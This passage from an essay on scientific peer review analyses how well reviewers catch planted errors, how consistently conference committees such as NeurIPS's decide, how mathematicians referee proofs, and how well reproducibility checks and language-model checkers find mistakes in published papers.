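Their later results allow a partial test of this explanation. Reviewers who think a paper might be publishable have good reason to keep going, since the authors will need to know what to fix. If stopping early were the main reason for the low counts, these reviewers should have reported more errors than those who rejected the papers, but Schroter and colleagues found that they reported fewer.

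This does not prove that no reviewers stopped early. People who notice more errors are more likely to reject a paper, so the reviewers who rejected the papers had probably noticed more than the others, and may have noticed more than they wrote down. Their scores are best read as minimums. But the reviewers who did not reject them had no obvious reason to stay silent about a major error, so most of their low scores probably reflect errors they missed.

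In Smith's account, a fifth of reviewers reported none of the eight planted errors. This also can't easily be explained by reviewers stopping once they found a fatal flaw, because they would normally have found at least one planted error by then. A few may have rejected the paper for a real weakness that the researchers hadn't planted, which wouldn't have counted, but this probably doesn't explain all of them.

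### One flaw or nine

As Schroter and colleagues acknowledge, the test papers were much worse than those journals usually send to reviewers. Most published papers with a serious problem probably have fewer than nine, so it is worth working out what the averages would mean for a paper with only one.

A reviewer who finds 2.58 of nine errors has about a 28.7 per cent chance of finding any given error and a 71.3 per cent chance of missing it. If two reviewers work independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.713 × 0.713, or about 51 per cent, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 49 per cent. With three reviewers, this rises to 64 per cent. In general, if each of *n* independent reviewers has a probability *p* of finding an error, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

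The chance that one reviewer finds at least one of nine errors is, by the same formula, 1 − 0.713⁹, or about 95 per cent. A reviewer with this detection rate will almost always find something wrong with a paper as bad as the *BMJ*'s test papers, and one fatal flaw is enough to reject it. But if the paper has only one error, the chance of finding it falls to 29 per cent.

Greenhalgh's defence therefore works well for papers full of flaws but is much weaker for a paper with one serious flaw, because a reviewer who misses that flaw has no others to find.

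These calculations assume that every error is equally easy to find and that a reviewer who finds one is no more or less likely to find another. Neither assumption holds in the data. Reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error, so the errors were not equally easy to find. The table shows how much this matters, using two invented errors whose average detection rate is also 29 per cent.

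| Error | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (half of reviewers report it) | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| Average | 29% | 49% | 64% |
| Hard (8 per cent report it) | 8% | 15% | 22% |

Two reviewers would find the easy error 75 per cent of the time and the hard one 15 per cent of the time. The average is 45 per cent, slightly below the 49 per cent for two errors of average difficulty. An editor who adds a third reviewer will probably learn about the easy error, but usually not the hard one.

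Reviewers also differ in how many errors they find. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that scores for the first paper had a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 1.9 errors. If every reviewer had the same 29 per cent chance of finding each error, it would be about 1.4. Some reviewers must have found many errors while others found hardly any.

As a result, more reviewers find nothing than the simple calculation predicts. For the paper with eight weaknesses, where reviewers found two on average, it predicts that 10 per cent would find none, but Smith says 20 per cent did. For the paper with nine errors, it gives a reviewer a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The beta-binomial, a standard model that lets reviewers differ in ability, lowers this to about 86 per cent when it is fitted to the observed spread, which is still high enough to support Greenhalgh's argument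 about very bad papers.

The 29 per cent figure may be wrong for a paper with one flaw. Reviewers might report a lone error more often than one of nine, because no earlier error would give them a reason to stop. But they might also miss it more often, because one obvious blunder can make a reviewer suspicious of the rest of a paper, and an otherwise excellent paper has no such blunder. A fairer test would plant a single serious error in a good manuscript and ask reviewers whether they had stopped early.

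### Did reviewers turn the bad papers away?

Reviewers did much better when judged on selection than on the number of errors they found. Schroter and colleagues thought reviewers should recommend rejecting all three papers. For the second paper, 76 per cent of the untrained reviewers recommended rejection, as did 84 per cent of those who had attended the workshop and 92 per cent of those who had studied alone. For the third, 74 per cent of the untrained reviewers and 91 per cent of those who had studied alone recommended rejection.

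If two untrained reviewers each have a 76 per cent chance of recommending rejection and decide independently, the chance that neither recommends it is about 6 per cent. An editor who rejected a paper whenever either reviewer recommended it would then have turned away nearly all of these papers, even though the reviewers had missed most of the errors.

This is good evidence for the selection view, but the researchers sent every reviewer a paper with planted errors, so we don't know how often the reviewers would have rejected the original versions. The *BMJ* has room for only a small share of the manuscripts it receives, and its reviewers may recommend rejection often. If 60 per cent of them would have rejected the original paper too, the nine major errors raised the rejection rate by only 16 percentage points.

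Trained reviewers found about one more error and were noticeably more likely to reject the paper. They may have become better judges, or a day spent learning about the flaws in trials may have made them harsher towards every paper. We can't tell which without their verdicts on sound papers.

Godlee and colleagues also found that reviewers who did not know the authors' names had about half the odds of recommending rejection, although they found just as many weaknesses. For example, if 60 per cent of the reviewers who knew the names recommended rejection, half the odds would mean that about 43 per cent of the others did. The estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could be close to zero, but it suggests that something other than a paper's flaws can influence whether reviewers recommend rejecting it.

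The good results also give little evidence of how well reviewers judge papers with one serious flaw. A reviewer can dislike a paper with nine major errors without being able to say exactly why, since almost any part of it may seem wrong. But a paper with a single flaw may look convincing, and a reviewer who misses it can reject the paper only for some other reason.

### Did they find what was wrong?

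The reviewers failed by the checking standard. All the planted errors were visible in the manuscripts, yet the average reviewer missed at least six of the nine major ones. By the simple calculation, about three major errors would remain even if an editor combined three reviewers' reports.

Missed errors matter most when the editor asks for revisions, because the authors will correct only the errors they hear about. Reviewers who recommend revision therefore need to be more thorough than those who recommend rejection, but in the *BMJ* trial the reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors.

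Journals share responsibility for the errors reviewers miss. The *BMJ* gave its reviewers its ordinary guidance, and nobody asked for the fuller list that Greenhalgh offered. A journal that wants reviewers to report every serious error could at least tell them so. Martyn's imaginary editor hopes that the journal's staff will identify serious design flaws, but admits that they usually lack the specialised knowledge to spot technical problems in methods or statistics, which is largely why they ask reviewers.

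### What readers could safely assume

When The Independent reported a talk in which Smith described the experiment, it told readers that peer review exists so that they "can have confidence that published findings are scientifically sound". Applying the reliance standard means asking how much confidence the results justify.

In a hypothetical batch of 100 manuscripts, 30 have one serious flaw each. Two reviewers read each manuscript and together catch the flaw 49 per cent of the time. The editor rejects every paper in which they find a flaw and accepts the rest. The journal would publish about 15 flawed papers along with the 70 sound ones, so 18 per cent of what it publishes would be flawed, compared with 30 per cent of submissions. Readers would have good reason to trust these papers more than unreviewed ones, but not to assume that peer review had removed the serious errors.

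The benefit shrinks if authors send their rejected papers elsewhere without fixing them. If a second journal reviews the 15 rejected papers in the same way, it will accept seven or eight of them. About 23 flawed papers would then be in print, or roughly a quarter of the total, and all of them would carry the same "peer reviewed" label.

The figures in this example are invented, and real editors do more than count objections, but some medical writers have drawn a similar conclusion from the *BMJ* trial. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* summarises an editorial that cites the 607 reviewers and suggests peer review could offer false reassurance.

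Martyn's editor also argues that readers write in about errors that reviewers missed. The *BMJ* had about 100,000 subscribers at the time, so each paper had thousands of possible critics. Individually, they may be no better than reviewers. The same NHS summary mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95 per cent of the 39 discrepancies in a report of a clinical trial.

Large numbers of readers can make up for this. If each reader has only a 5 per cent chance of noticing a particular discrepancy, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 60 independent readers will notice it. But most subscribers, unlike those 260 people, haven't agreed to look for discrepancies.

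## How well reviewers judge importance and plausibility

The *BMJ*'s experiments included no sound papers, so they can't show whether reviewers can tell good papers from ordinary ones, an ability the selection view depends on. Researchers can test this more directly by giving the same paper to two separate groups of reviewers and comparing their verdicts, or by checking a few years later whether the papers reviewers liked did better than the ones they disliked.

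The first test can show that reviewers are unreliable, but not that they are right. If two committees disagree about a paper that has one correct verdict, one of them must be wrong, but they may both be wrong even when they agree. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, imagine committees that choose papers by how many references each paper includes, which would make their decisions consistent but not correct.

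The second test needs some measure of how a paper turned out. Researchers usually count citations, meaning later papers that refer to it.

### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014, the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25 per cent of the papers, and Lawrence predicted 20 per cent. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166, or 25.9 per cent.

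*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. This time nobody on the committees knew that a second copy of the paper existed. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0 per cent.

Committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. In 2021 the two committees accepted 206 and 195 of the papers, an average of 22.7 per cent. If both had chosen papers at random at that rate, the chance that one would accept a given paper and the other reject it would be 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1 per cent. The table compares the actual results with the average results expected from random choice.

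| Committees' verdicts | 2014 | 2014, by lot | 2021 | 2021, by lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 22 | 11 | 99 | 46 |
| Only one accepts | 43 | 64 | 203 | 310 |
| Neither accepts | 101 | 90 | 580 | 527 |

In both years, the two committees agreed to accept about twice as many papers as they would have by choosing at random. But each year, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted (49.5 per cent in 2014 and 50.6 per cent in 2021), compared with about three quarters if they had chosen at random.

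Rejections look more reliable, mostly because committees turn down most papers. A paper that one committee turned down in 2021 had only a 14.9 per cent chance of being accepted by the other, but a lottery would have accepted only about 23 per cent of those papers.

The 580 papers in the last row include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews, and no committee decided on those. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) leaves them out, which raises the disagreement to 26.6 per cent. The disagreement expected from drawing lots also rises, to about 39 per cent, so the committees still do better than chance by a similar margin.

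Authors may also have affected the results, because for 50 of the papers they replied only to the committee that had given the higher scores. The conference accepted just two of those 50, so this can't explain much of the disagreement.

Huang describes the 2014 and 2021 experiments as the only direct measurements of how often a new set of reviewers would change a conference's decision. To get more recent figures, Huang built a statistical model from the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. Two simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of papers, with no clear increase over time even though submissions grew about 24-fold. The model may underestimate disagreement, since with four reviewers per paper it gave 21.9 per cent for 2021, compared with 26.6 per cent in the real experiment.

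### What the committees disagreed about

After the 2021 experiment, the organisers showed area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48 per cent of the replies, they said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. If we count a narrow acceptance and a narrow rejection as the same verdict, the rate of disagreement falls from 23 to 16 per cent.

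Other committees did disagree about how valuable a contribution was or how much its limitations mattered. In a third group of cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. The organisers received replies about only 99 of the 203 papers, so we don't know how common this was. But four papers that one committee had accepted were eventually rejected for a fatal flaw, so a paper's selection can depend on whether anybody checks it.

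Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, went back to the reviews of 298 accepted papers from the same experiment. They used a language model to split the reviews into separate points and match them between the two committees. Only 34 per cent of the points had a match. General evaluations matched more often (40 per cent) than specific points that someone could check against the paper (31 per cent). So the reviewers often noticed different things, rather than just weighing the same things differently.

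For 101 of the papers, a language model also checked the points against the text. Points that both committees had made were no more likely to be right than points that only one had made. This fits Cortes and Lawrence's warning about consistency, but the model had only the final versions, in which the authors may already have fixed some of the problems.

### How much of a score is personal

Cortes and Lawrence also tried to work out where the disagreement came from. They treated each reviewer's score as the sum of three parts:

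score = quality that all reviewers see + this reviewer's general leniency + this reviewer's own opinion of the paper

Across about 6,000 scores, the estimated variance was 1.28 for the part of a score that reviewers shared, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for personal opinion. Correcting for leniency left a variance of 2.55, and personal opinion made up half of it.

Averaging several scores helps because personal opinions partly cancel out. With three reviewers, the variance from personal opinion falls from 1.27 to 0.42, and the opinion reviewers share accounts for about 75 per cent of the variance in the average score. But conferences accept only the papers near the top, where small differences in score decide the outcome. When Cortes and Lawrence simulated a conference with three reviewers per paper, a second committee accepted only a little over 60 per cent of the papers the first had accepted.

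Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part "objective quality", but the model only shows that reviewers share it. Reviewers who trained in similar places may share a prejudice as easily as an insight. In *APRES* (2026), committees of language models agreed with one another more than the human committees at NeurIPS had, but models with similar training could well make the same mistakes.

### Measuring agreement beyond chance

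Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If *F* is how often two people agree and *E* is how often they would agree by chance, then κ = (*F* − *E*) / (1 − *E*). Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The 2021 committees agreed on 77.0 per cent of the papers and would have agreed on 64.9 per cent by chance, so their kappa was about 0.34, compared with about 0.33 in 2014.

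A famous older test shows why the correction matters. According to *Publishing Without Journals* (2026), the psychologists Peters and Ceci took twelve published articles, gave the authors invented, less prestigious affiliations, and sent the articles back to the journals that had printed them. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. The journals reviewed nine of the articles again and rejected eight, mostly for serious flaws in their methods.

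If the journals usually rejected 80 per cent of submissions, we would expect them to reject about seven out of nine articles picked at random, so this result is close to chance. The second verdicts may have had almost nothing to do with the first. With only nine articles it is hard to be sure, and the new affiliations may have put off some reviewers.

Kappa also figures in arguments about whether mathematics is special. In 2000, Rothwell and Martyn found little or no agreement between reviewers in clinical neuroscience. In 2010, Geist and colleagues found considerably higher kappas at conferences in mathematics and theoretical computer science. This difference alone doesn't show that mathematicians agree more because a proof is either correct or not.

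Referees can catch every error and still agree only slightly more often than chance would predict, because they judge more than correctness. Suppose 20 per cent of submissions to a mathematics journal contain a fatal error, and every referee rejects all of them. Each referee also rejects half of the correct papers on taste, independently of the other referees. Two referees will then agree on all the flawed papers and half of the correct ones, or 60 per cent of submissions. Each accepts 40 per cent of all papers, so chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6², or 52 per cent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only 0.08 / 0.48, or about 0.17.

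Suppose two referees never notice an error but have similar taste. If each accepts half of the papers and they agree 80 per cent of the time, their kappa is 0.6. A high kappa in mathematics could therefore mean that mathematicians like the same kinds of paper, and a low one would not show that they disagree about proofs. To find out whether they agree more about correctness, someone would have to ask them about it separately.

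### Do the papers that reviewers like do better?

*Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) studied what happened to manuscripts after three leading medical journals had judged them. According to the summary *In This Issue* (2015), the sample was 1,008 manuscripts from 2003 and 2004, and the journals were *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*.

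On average, the judgments predicted citations fairly well. A Chinese summary of the study, 生物360's *分析科学同行评审的有效性* (2015), explains that manuscripts with lower reviewer scores later received fewer citations. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review also received fewer citations than those rejected after review. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited manuscripts.

These journals reject most of what they receive, so this is less damning than it sounds. A lottery that accepted one manuscript in ten would have had a 23 per cent chance of missing all 14. But it's hard to believe that the journals were good at recognising exceptional papers. The reviewers deserve little of the blame, because editors had rejected 12 of the 14 without sending them out for review.

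A journal's decision can affect citations, because a paper in *The Lancet* gets more readers than the same paper elsewhere. To account for this, researchers can compare a rejected manuscript with other papers in the journal that eventually published it. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected manuscripts received on average 40.3 per cent as many citations as the median paper in their new journal. The new journal's prestige can't explain that gap, so the people who rejected these manuscripts had probably noticed that they were weak, or at least uninteresting.

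Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern seven years after their NeurIPS experiment. Reviewers' scores for the 414 papers accepted in 2014 had no significant correlation with later citations (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewing had been "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers".

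The first half of that conclusion seems generous. A correlation of 0.22 means scores accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in citations (on the logarithmic scale Cortes and Lawrence used), and one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. But Cortes and Lawrence couldn't trace 584 of the rejected papers. If many of those were weak papers that nobody published, reviewers did better than the correlation suggests.

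The second half needs some caution too, because accepted papers mostly had high scores, and it is hard to find a correlation when the scores barely differ. But other evidence suggests that reviewers struggle to pick out the best papers. In the 2021 experiment, the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations and agreed on only three, compared with about one expected by chance.

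Asking reviewers directly about a paper's importance may not help them judge it better. In 2014 NeurIPS asked them in a separate question whether a paper might have a major impact, and their answers correlated only weakly (0.16) with the citations of accepted papers. The two committees also agreed less on impact (0.27) than on overall quality (0.55). Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better (0.25) than their impact or quality scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers confident and also attract citations.

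### Attention is not truth

All of these studies measure how much attention a paper got. Researchers cite papers because they are true, but also because they are fashionable, or to attack them. A reviewer who had recommended rejecting the much-cited arsenic paper because its chemistry was implausible would have been right, but in a study like these would be counted as having missed an important paper.

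Citations are also an incomplete measure of importance. Cortes and Lawrence point out that citations don't show whether companies or governments use a finding. A trial that persuaded doctors to stop prescribing a useless tablet might matter a great deal to patients even if few researchers cited it.

The studies provide even less evidence about how well reviewers judge plausibility. To test this, researchers could ask reviewers how likely a result is to hold up, then repeat the study and compare. Overall scores can't replace these estimates, because a reviewer may give a low score to a result they firmly believe but find dull.

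### Should reviewers agree?

Defenders of peer review can reply that reviewers may reasonably disagree about importance, since two experts can both understand a paper perfectly and still differ over whether anyone needs it. In a 2021 survey of NeurIPS authors, even co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better around a third of the time.

Cortes and Lawrence argue that inconsistency can be useful. If all reviewers had the same prejudice against some kind of paper, it could never be published. If reviewers vary, and the paper has a 25 per cent chance of acceptance at each of three conferences, it has a 58 per cent chance of being accepted somewhere. *B* (2016), from the European Association of Science Editors, warns in its summary of Siler and colleagues' study that attempts to raise the average quality of published papers may also lead journals to reject more work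 that is unconventional or outstanding.

This is a good defence of reviewers who disagree about importance, but it makes acceptance less meaningful. If different reviewers would have rejected half of a conference's accepted papers, an employer who counts a young researcher's papers there is partly counting luck. Cortes and Lawrence warn against judging researchers this way. The defence also doesn't cover a committee that accepted an incorrect proof because nobody on it noticed the mistake.

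### Can selection excuse the missed errors?

Peer review is partly defensible as a way to select papers. Reviewers choose better than chance, and the papers they dislike tend to attract less interest later. An editor who can publish only one paper in five has good reason to ask for their opinion, as long as nobody treats the result as a precise ranking.

But missed errors can still matter. Rejected papers are often published elsewhere. Of the 680 rejected NeurIPS papers that Cortes and Lawrence traced, 427 had appeared in other journals or conferences. A doctor reading about the blood-pressure tablet needs to know whether it works. If the percentages are wrong, it doesn't help much that two or three experts found the trial interesting and other researchers later cited it.

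Beygelzimer and colleagues mention that reviewers could avoid arguments about importance by judging only technical correctness, as they do at *PLOS ONE*. They would no longer have to judge impact, on which the 2014 committees agreed so poorly. But their only job would then be to find errors, and the *BMJ*'s reviewers found fewer than a third of those.

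## What happens when checking correctness is the explicit task

Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent a little under two hours on each paper, and nobody told them to list every error. They might have found far more if the journal had asked them to check everything and given them the time. Mathematics is a good field for testing this, because its referees know they are supposed to consider whether a paper is correct, and in principle they can repeat the whole work by reading the paper.

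In *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) studied what referees do in practice, using 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors, and about 100 referees' reports from the interviewees. Most of the editors worked for well-regarded journals, so refereeing elsewhere may be worse.

### How referees read a proof

The interviewees said refereeing a paper took them eight to ten hours on average. Some had spent 50 hours on a single paper, and one interviewee remembered six weeks of doing almost nothing else. In other disciplines, reported times range from two to six hours.

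Checking a mathematics paper takes so long that editors usually ask only one referee and regard a second check as a waste of effort. That referee may spend more time on the paper than the six hours that three medical reviewers would give it at two hours each, but there is no second referee to notice what the first one misses.

Referees rarely go through a paper line by line, even with ten hours. They first work out the structure of the argument, then look for the steps they would not have known how to do themselves. Someone who has worked on the same problem knows where earlier attempts failed. One interviewee would open a 70-page paper at page 37 because the difficulty had to be there.

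Referees also read more slowly when something looks wrong. A theorem may seem too strong, or the method too weak to prove it. A minor result may not fit what the referee knows from other papers, or the writing may suddenly become careless.

Referees pay much less attention to the parts that look plausible. One referee of a 34-page paper read the first part closely, found it excellent and simply believed the second. So even mathematicians verify only some of a paper, and they choose which parts by how plausible they look. This is a sensible way to spend ten hours, but authors tend to make mistakes in steps they thought too obvious to explain, and those steps may seem obvious to the referee too.

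Referees seldom find a mistake that invalidates a result. More often they find a gap, a step they can't understand. Published proofs leave out routine steps because nobody could follow a proof that included them all. A gap may be an ordinary abbreviation or may hide an error, and the referee often can't tell which. One referee wrote that a proof had a gap but admitted they didn't know how serious it was. Another withdrew an earlier objection in the second round of review because they couldn't see why they had made it.

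A referee who asks the author to explain a faulty line in a proof draws attention to the right place without identifying the error. Often the author then fills the gap, but sometimes the author discovers that it can't be filled and withdraws the paper. Researchers who planted errors in proofs would have to decide how to count such reports.

### Judging importance before checking

The leading mathematics journals avoid checking most of the papers they receive. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*, describes how they split refereeing into two stages in the early 2000s. An editor first asks a senior mathematician for a "quick opinion" on whether the paper would deserve publication if its proofs were correct. The editor asks someone, often a younger mathematician, to check the proofs only if that opinion is favourable.

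One editor expected experts giving a quick opinion to look at the paper for one to five minutes, and another thought half an hour was enough to get a good idea of its significance. The experts mostly read the introduction, and some have already heard the author lecture on the result. They often answer by naming a journal of the right level.

Journals adopted this system because submissions were growing much faster than the number of experts willing to referee them. Most rejected papers were turned down because they weren't interesting enough, not because they were wrong, and their authors had sometimes waited more than a year to learn this. If a journal receives 100 papers and a proper check takes ten hours, checking them all would take 1,000 hours. If experts first spend half an hour on each paper and recommend 15 for checking, the total falls to 200 hours.

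Editors told Greiffenhagen that at some journals, a paper that passes the first stage has an 80 to 90 per cent chance of acceptance, because it then only has to be correct. At others the chance is below half, because the second referee judges importance again. These figures are editors' impressions, not statistics.

Under this arrangement, authors risk only a fast rejection, so they now send more papers to the top journals. One mathematician received three requests for quick opinions during a one-hour interview. Some editors also worry that an expert who glances at a very technical paper will miss its value.

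In other fields, people argue about whether reviewers are there to select papers or to check them. These journals separate the two jobs and give them to different people. Selection comes first because it takes less work, but editors do not regard it as enough. A paper rejected at the first stage has not been checked for correctness, so that task is left to the next journal.

### Who gets a thorough check

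Editors disagree about how thoroughly referees should check proofs. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent a questionnaire to 27 editors and got 13 replies. Of the 11 who answered the question about this, six thought referees should check all proofs in detail and five thought they should check some. One of the six added that, realistically, they were happy to find a referee who checked some.

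The editors expected a referee to spend anything from 5 to 80 hours checking correctness. On average, they estimated that 52.3 per cent of referees did a good job of it. Editors of top journals put the figure at 61.3 per cent, and editors of middling ones put it at 42.5 per cent. These are rough guesses based on few replies, but the editors read referees' reports regularly.

Geist and colleagues point out that a mathematician who uses a published theorem without rereading its proof relies on the paper's referee and on the referees of the papers it uses. If a new result depends on three published papers, and each had a 52.3 per cent chance of getting a good check, the chance that all three did is about 14 per cent. Papers can be correct without a good check, so this does not mean that 86 per cent of such results are in doubt.

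*Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Mejia-Ramos and Weber, 2014) surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments. It found that they read published proofs mostly for insight, not to check them, and commonly consider the reputation of the author and the journal. They read quite differently when refereeing. However, Dreher and Heinze (2018) note that more than half of the participants had never refereed a paper. According to Greiffenhagen, 54 participants described their refereeing, and they varied in whether they checked every detail or trusted certain authors.

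This trust can become circular. Readers believe a published proof partly because a referee has checked it, but the referee may have checked it lightly because the author's earlier papers were published and nobody has found fault with them. Mathematics referees usually know who wrote the paper, and Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought established authors were treated more leniently. One editor who replied to Geist and colleagues said that almost nothing needed checking if the author was well known, since it was the author's responsibility to submit a correct paper.

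Referees look harder at a paper when an expert has moved into an unfamiliar area or when the author is known for sloppy work. But one editor thought the hardest cases were very technical papers by very good mathematicians, where everyone believed the conclusion but the proof was wrong in some deep and subtle way. A light check is unlikely to find that kind of error.

Everyone Greiffenhagen interviewed held the author primarily responsible for correctness. One editor said the author was 100 per cent responsible and the referee 85 per cent. Under official guidelines, the referee need only be "reasonably convinced". Some junior mathematicians nevertheless wait for a journal to accept their result before daring to use it themselves, a practice other interviewees thought unacceptable.

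All this evidence comes from mathematicians' own accounts, which may not match what they do. Mejia-Ramos and Weber found that 92 per cent of mathematicians agreed that they often skim a published proof before reading it line by line. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, tracked the eye movements of ten mathematicians reading papers in their own fields, and none skimmed first. These mathematicians may have counted their whole reading, which lasted up to 65 minutes, as the skim. They were reading to understand the papers, not to referee them, but the result is a reason to be careful with referees' accounts of their habits.

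### Two months on one section

In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than 350 years. According to Nautilus, the editor of *Inventiones Mathematicae* divided the 200-page manuscript among six reviewers. One of them, Nick Katz, spent two months examining every logical step in his section with a colleague, Luc Illusie.

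When they couldn't follow something, Katz emailed Wiles, who explained it. In late August one explanation did not satisfy them, and the problem turned out to be a fundamental flaw. Wiles needed about another year, and help from his former student Richard Taylor, to find a way round it.

Katz found the error as a referee, but Greiffenhagen, citing a book by Simon Singh, notes that he had missed it when he attended Wiles's lecture course on the proof. Several things had changed at once, since Katz now had a written text, two months, a colleague and an author who answered questions. But we can at least rule out that he lacked the ability to see the error the first time.

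If Katz and Illusie worked on nothing else, they spent more than 600 hours on one of six parts. A journal can ask for that much work when the theorem is famous and the referees badly want to know whether the proof works, but not for an ordinary paper that few people will read.

Asking for a thorough check also does little good if the editors ignore the answer. Geist and colleagues recount that in 1953 an editor at *Econometrica* chose the mathematician Cecil Phipps to check the mathematics in a paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu. Phipps strongly objected to publication, but the journal accepted the paper, relying on another referee's report of a few lines and on comments from the editor, who had decided not to check the mathematics thoroughly. Economists soon accepted the theorem, so the editors may have been right to overrule Phipps, but they did not base their decision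 on a completed check.

### When careful checkers disagree

More time doesn't always settle whether a paper is correct. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper they both believed was wrong, without finding a mistake. Another editor could not understand why nobody would give an opinion on a paper, until someone at a party explained that specialists doubted the result but had not yet found the error.

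The best-known case of this kind is still unresolved. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki posted what he said was a proof of the abc conjecture, a problem about how whole numbers add and multiply. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued that it was not a proof. A journal whose chief editor is Mochizuki published it in 2021, and many mathematicians have suspended judgment.

Mathematicians can disagree about short proofs too. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a purported undergraduate calculus proof was valid. Although the task was explicit, they disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, which suggests that people were applying different standards and not just overlooking errors.

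But that argument may have been unusual. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians, who were divided over one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but largely agreed that the typical proofs, which used standard methods, were valid. Most of what a referee reads is closer to these typical proofs.

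Mathematicians often find errors only when they try to use a result. Greiffenhagen's interviewees said authors are especially likely to find the errors in their own papers. One had to withdraw a paper from *Inventiones* after spotting, in the final page proofs, a serious mistake that the referee had missed. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving any of seven famous problems, won't pay until at least two years after publication, and only if mathematicians generally accept the solution. Most of the interviewees still trusted published papers more than unreviewed ones, and one said that review "adds a bit of certainty".

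### Rerunning the numbers

Outside mathematics, some journals have assigned part of the checking to staff. In 2015 the *American Journal of Political Science* began to require, before final acceptance, that a university archive reproduce a paper's tables and figures from the authors' data and code. *Should Journals Be Responsible for Reproducibility?* (Jacoby, Lafferty-Hess and Christian, 2017) estimates that this takes about eight hours per manuscript and reports that authors usually had to resubmit their files at least once. Since 2019, a data editor at the American Economic Association has checked the data and code behind accepted papers.

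Eight hours is close to what a mathematician spends on refereeing, but the staff check only that the authors' files produce the authors' numbers. This check would miss all four flaws in the blood-pressure trial. The script with the swapped age labels would run without error and give the same false benefit for older patients. It would still divide by 80 instead of 100 and treat the thirty invented readings like any others. The staff would not examine how the doctors chose patients. A rerun does catch numbers that someone copied wrongly or calculated with an old version of the data, and it leaves files that a suspicious reader can examine later.

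Some checks take almost no effort. Statcheck, a free program, finds statistical tests in a psychology paper and recalculates their p-values from other numbers that authors normally report beside them. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016) ran the program on more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. Half of the papers had at least one p-value that did not match its test. One paper in eight had a mismatch large enough that it might have changed whether the result counted as statistically significant.

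Statcheck raises false alarms, for example when authors adjust a p-value for a good reason that the program doesn't recognise. It also misses results in tables or unusual formats. But the main finding is hard to explain by the difficulty of the task. A reviewer with a calculator could have found many of these errors in a minute or two each, so evidently few reviewers tried.

ERROR, a programme that researchers at the University of Bern launched in 2024, pays reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs to examine an influential published paper, plus a bonus based on how serious the errors they find are. The idea comes from software companies that reward people for reporting bugs. The organisers had 250,000 francs and hoped to cover about 100 papers in four years, which is 2,500 francs per paper. At that rate, checking 10,000 papers would cost 25 million francs. Authors also have to agree to take part,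 and those who suspect a problem in their work are presumably less willing, so the programme's results can't be used to estimate how common errors are in general.

### Language models as checkers

A language model can read a whole paper for much less than 2,500 francs, but it is hard to know which of its objections to believe. Son and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a benchmark called SPOT from 83 published papers containing 91 errors, each serious enough to have led to a correction or a retraction. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1 per cent of the errors. Only 6.1 per cent of the problems it reported matched a known error, so for every match it reported about 15 other problems.

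Some of those other reports may have been right, because nobody had listed every error in the papers. The models also date from early 2025, and newer ones are far more capable. Later that year, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (*To Err Is Human*) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in published papers about AI. Experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263 (83 per cent).

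The two percentages are not directly comparable. To score on SPOT, a model had to find a particular serious error, whereas the later checker got credit for any genuine mistake, and most of the mistakes it found were minor. Its 83 per cent also leaves out the errors it missed, so it is not a detection rate.

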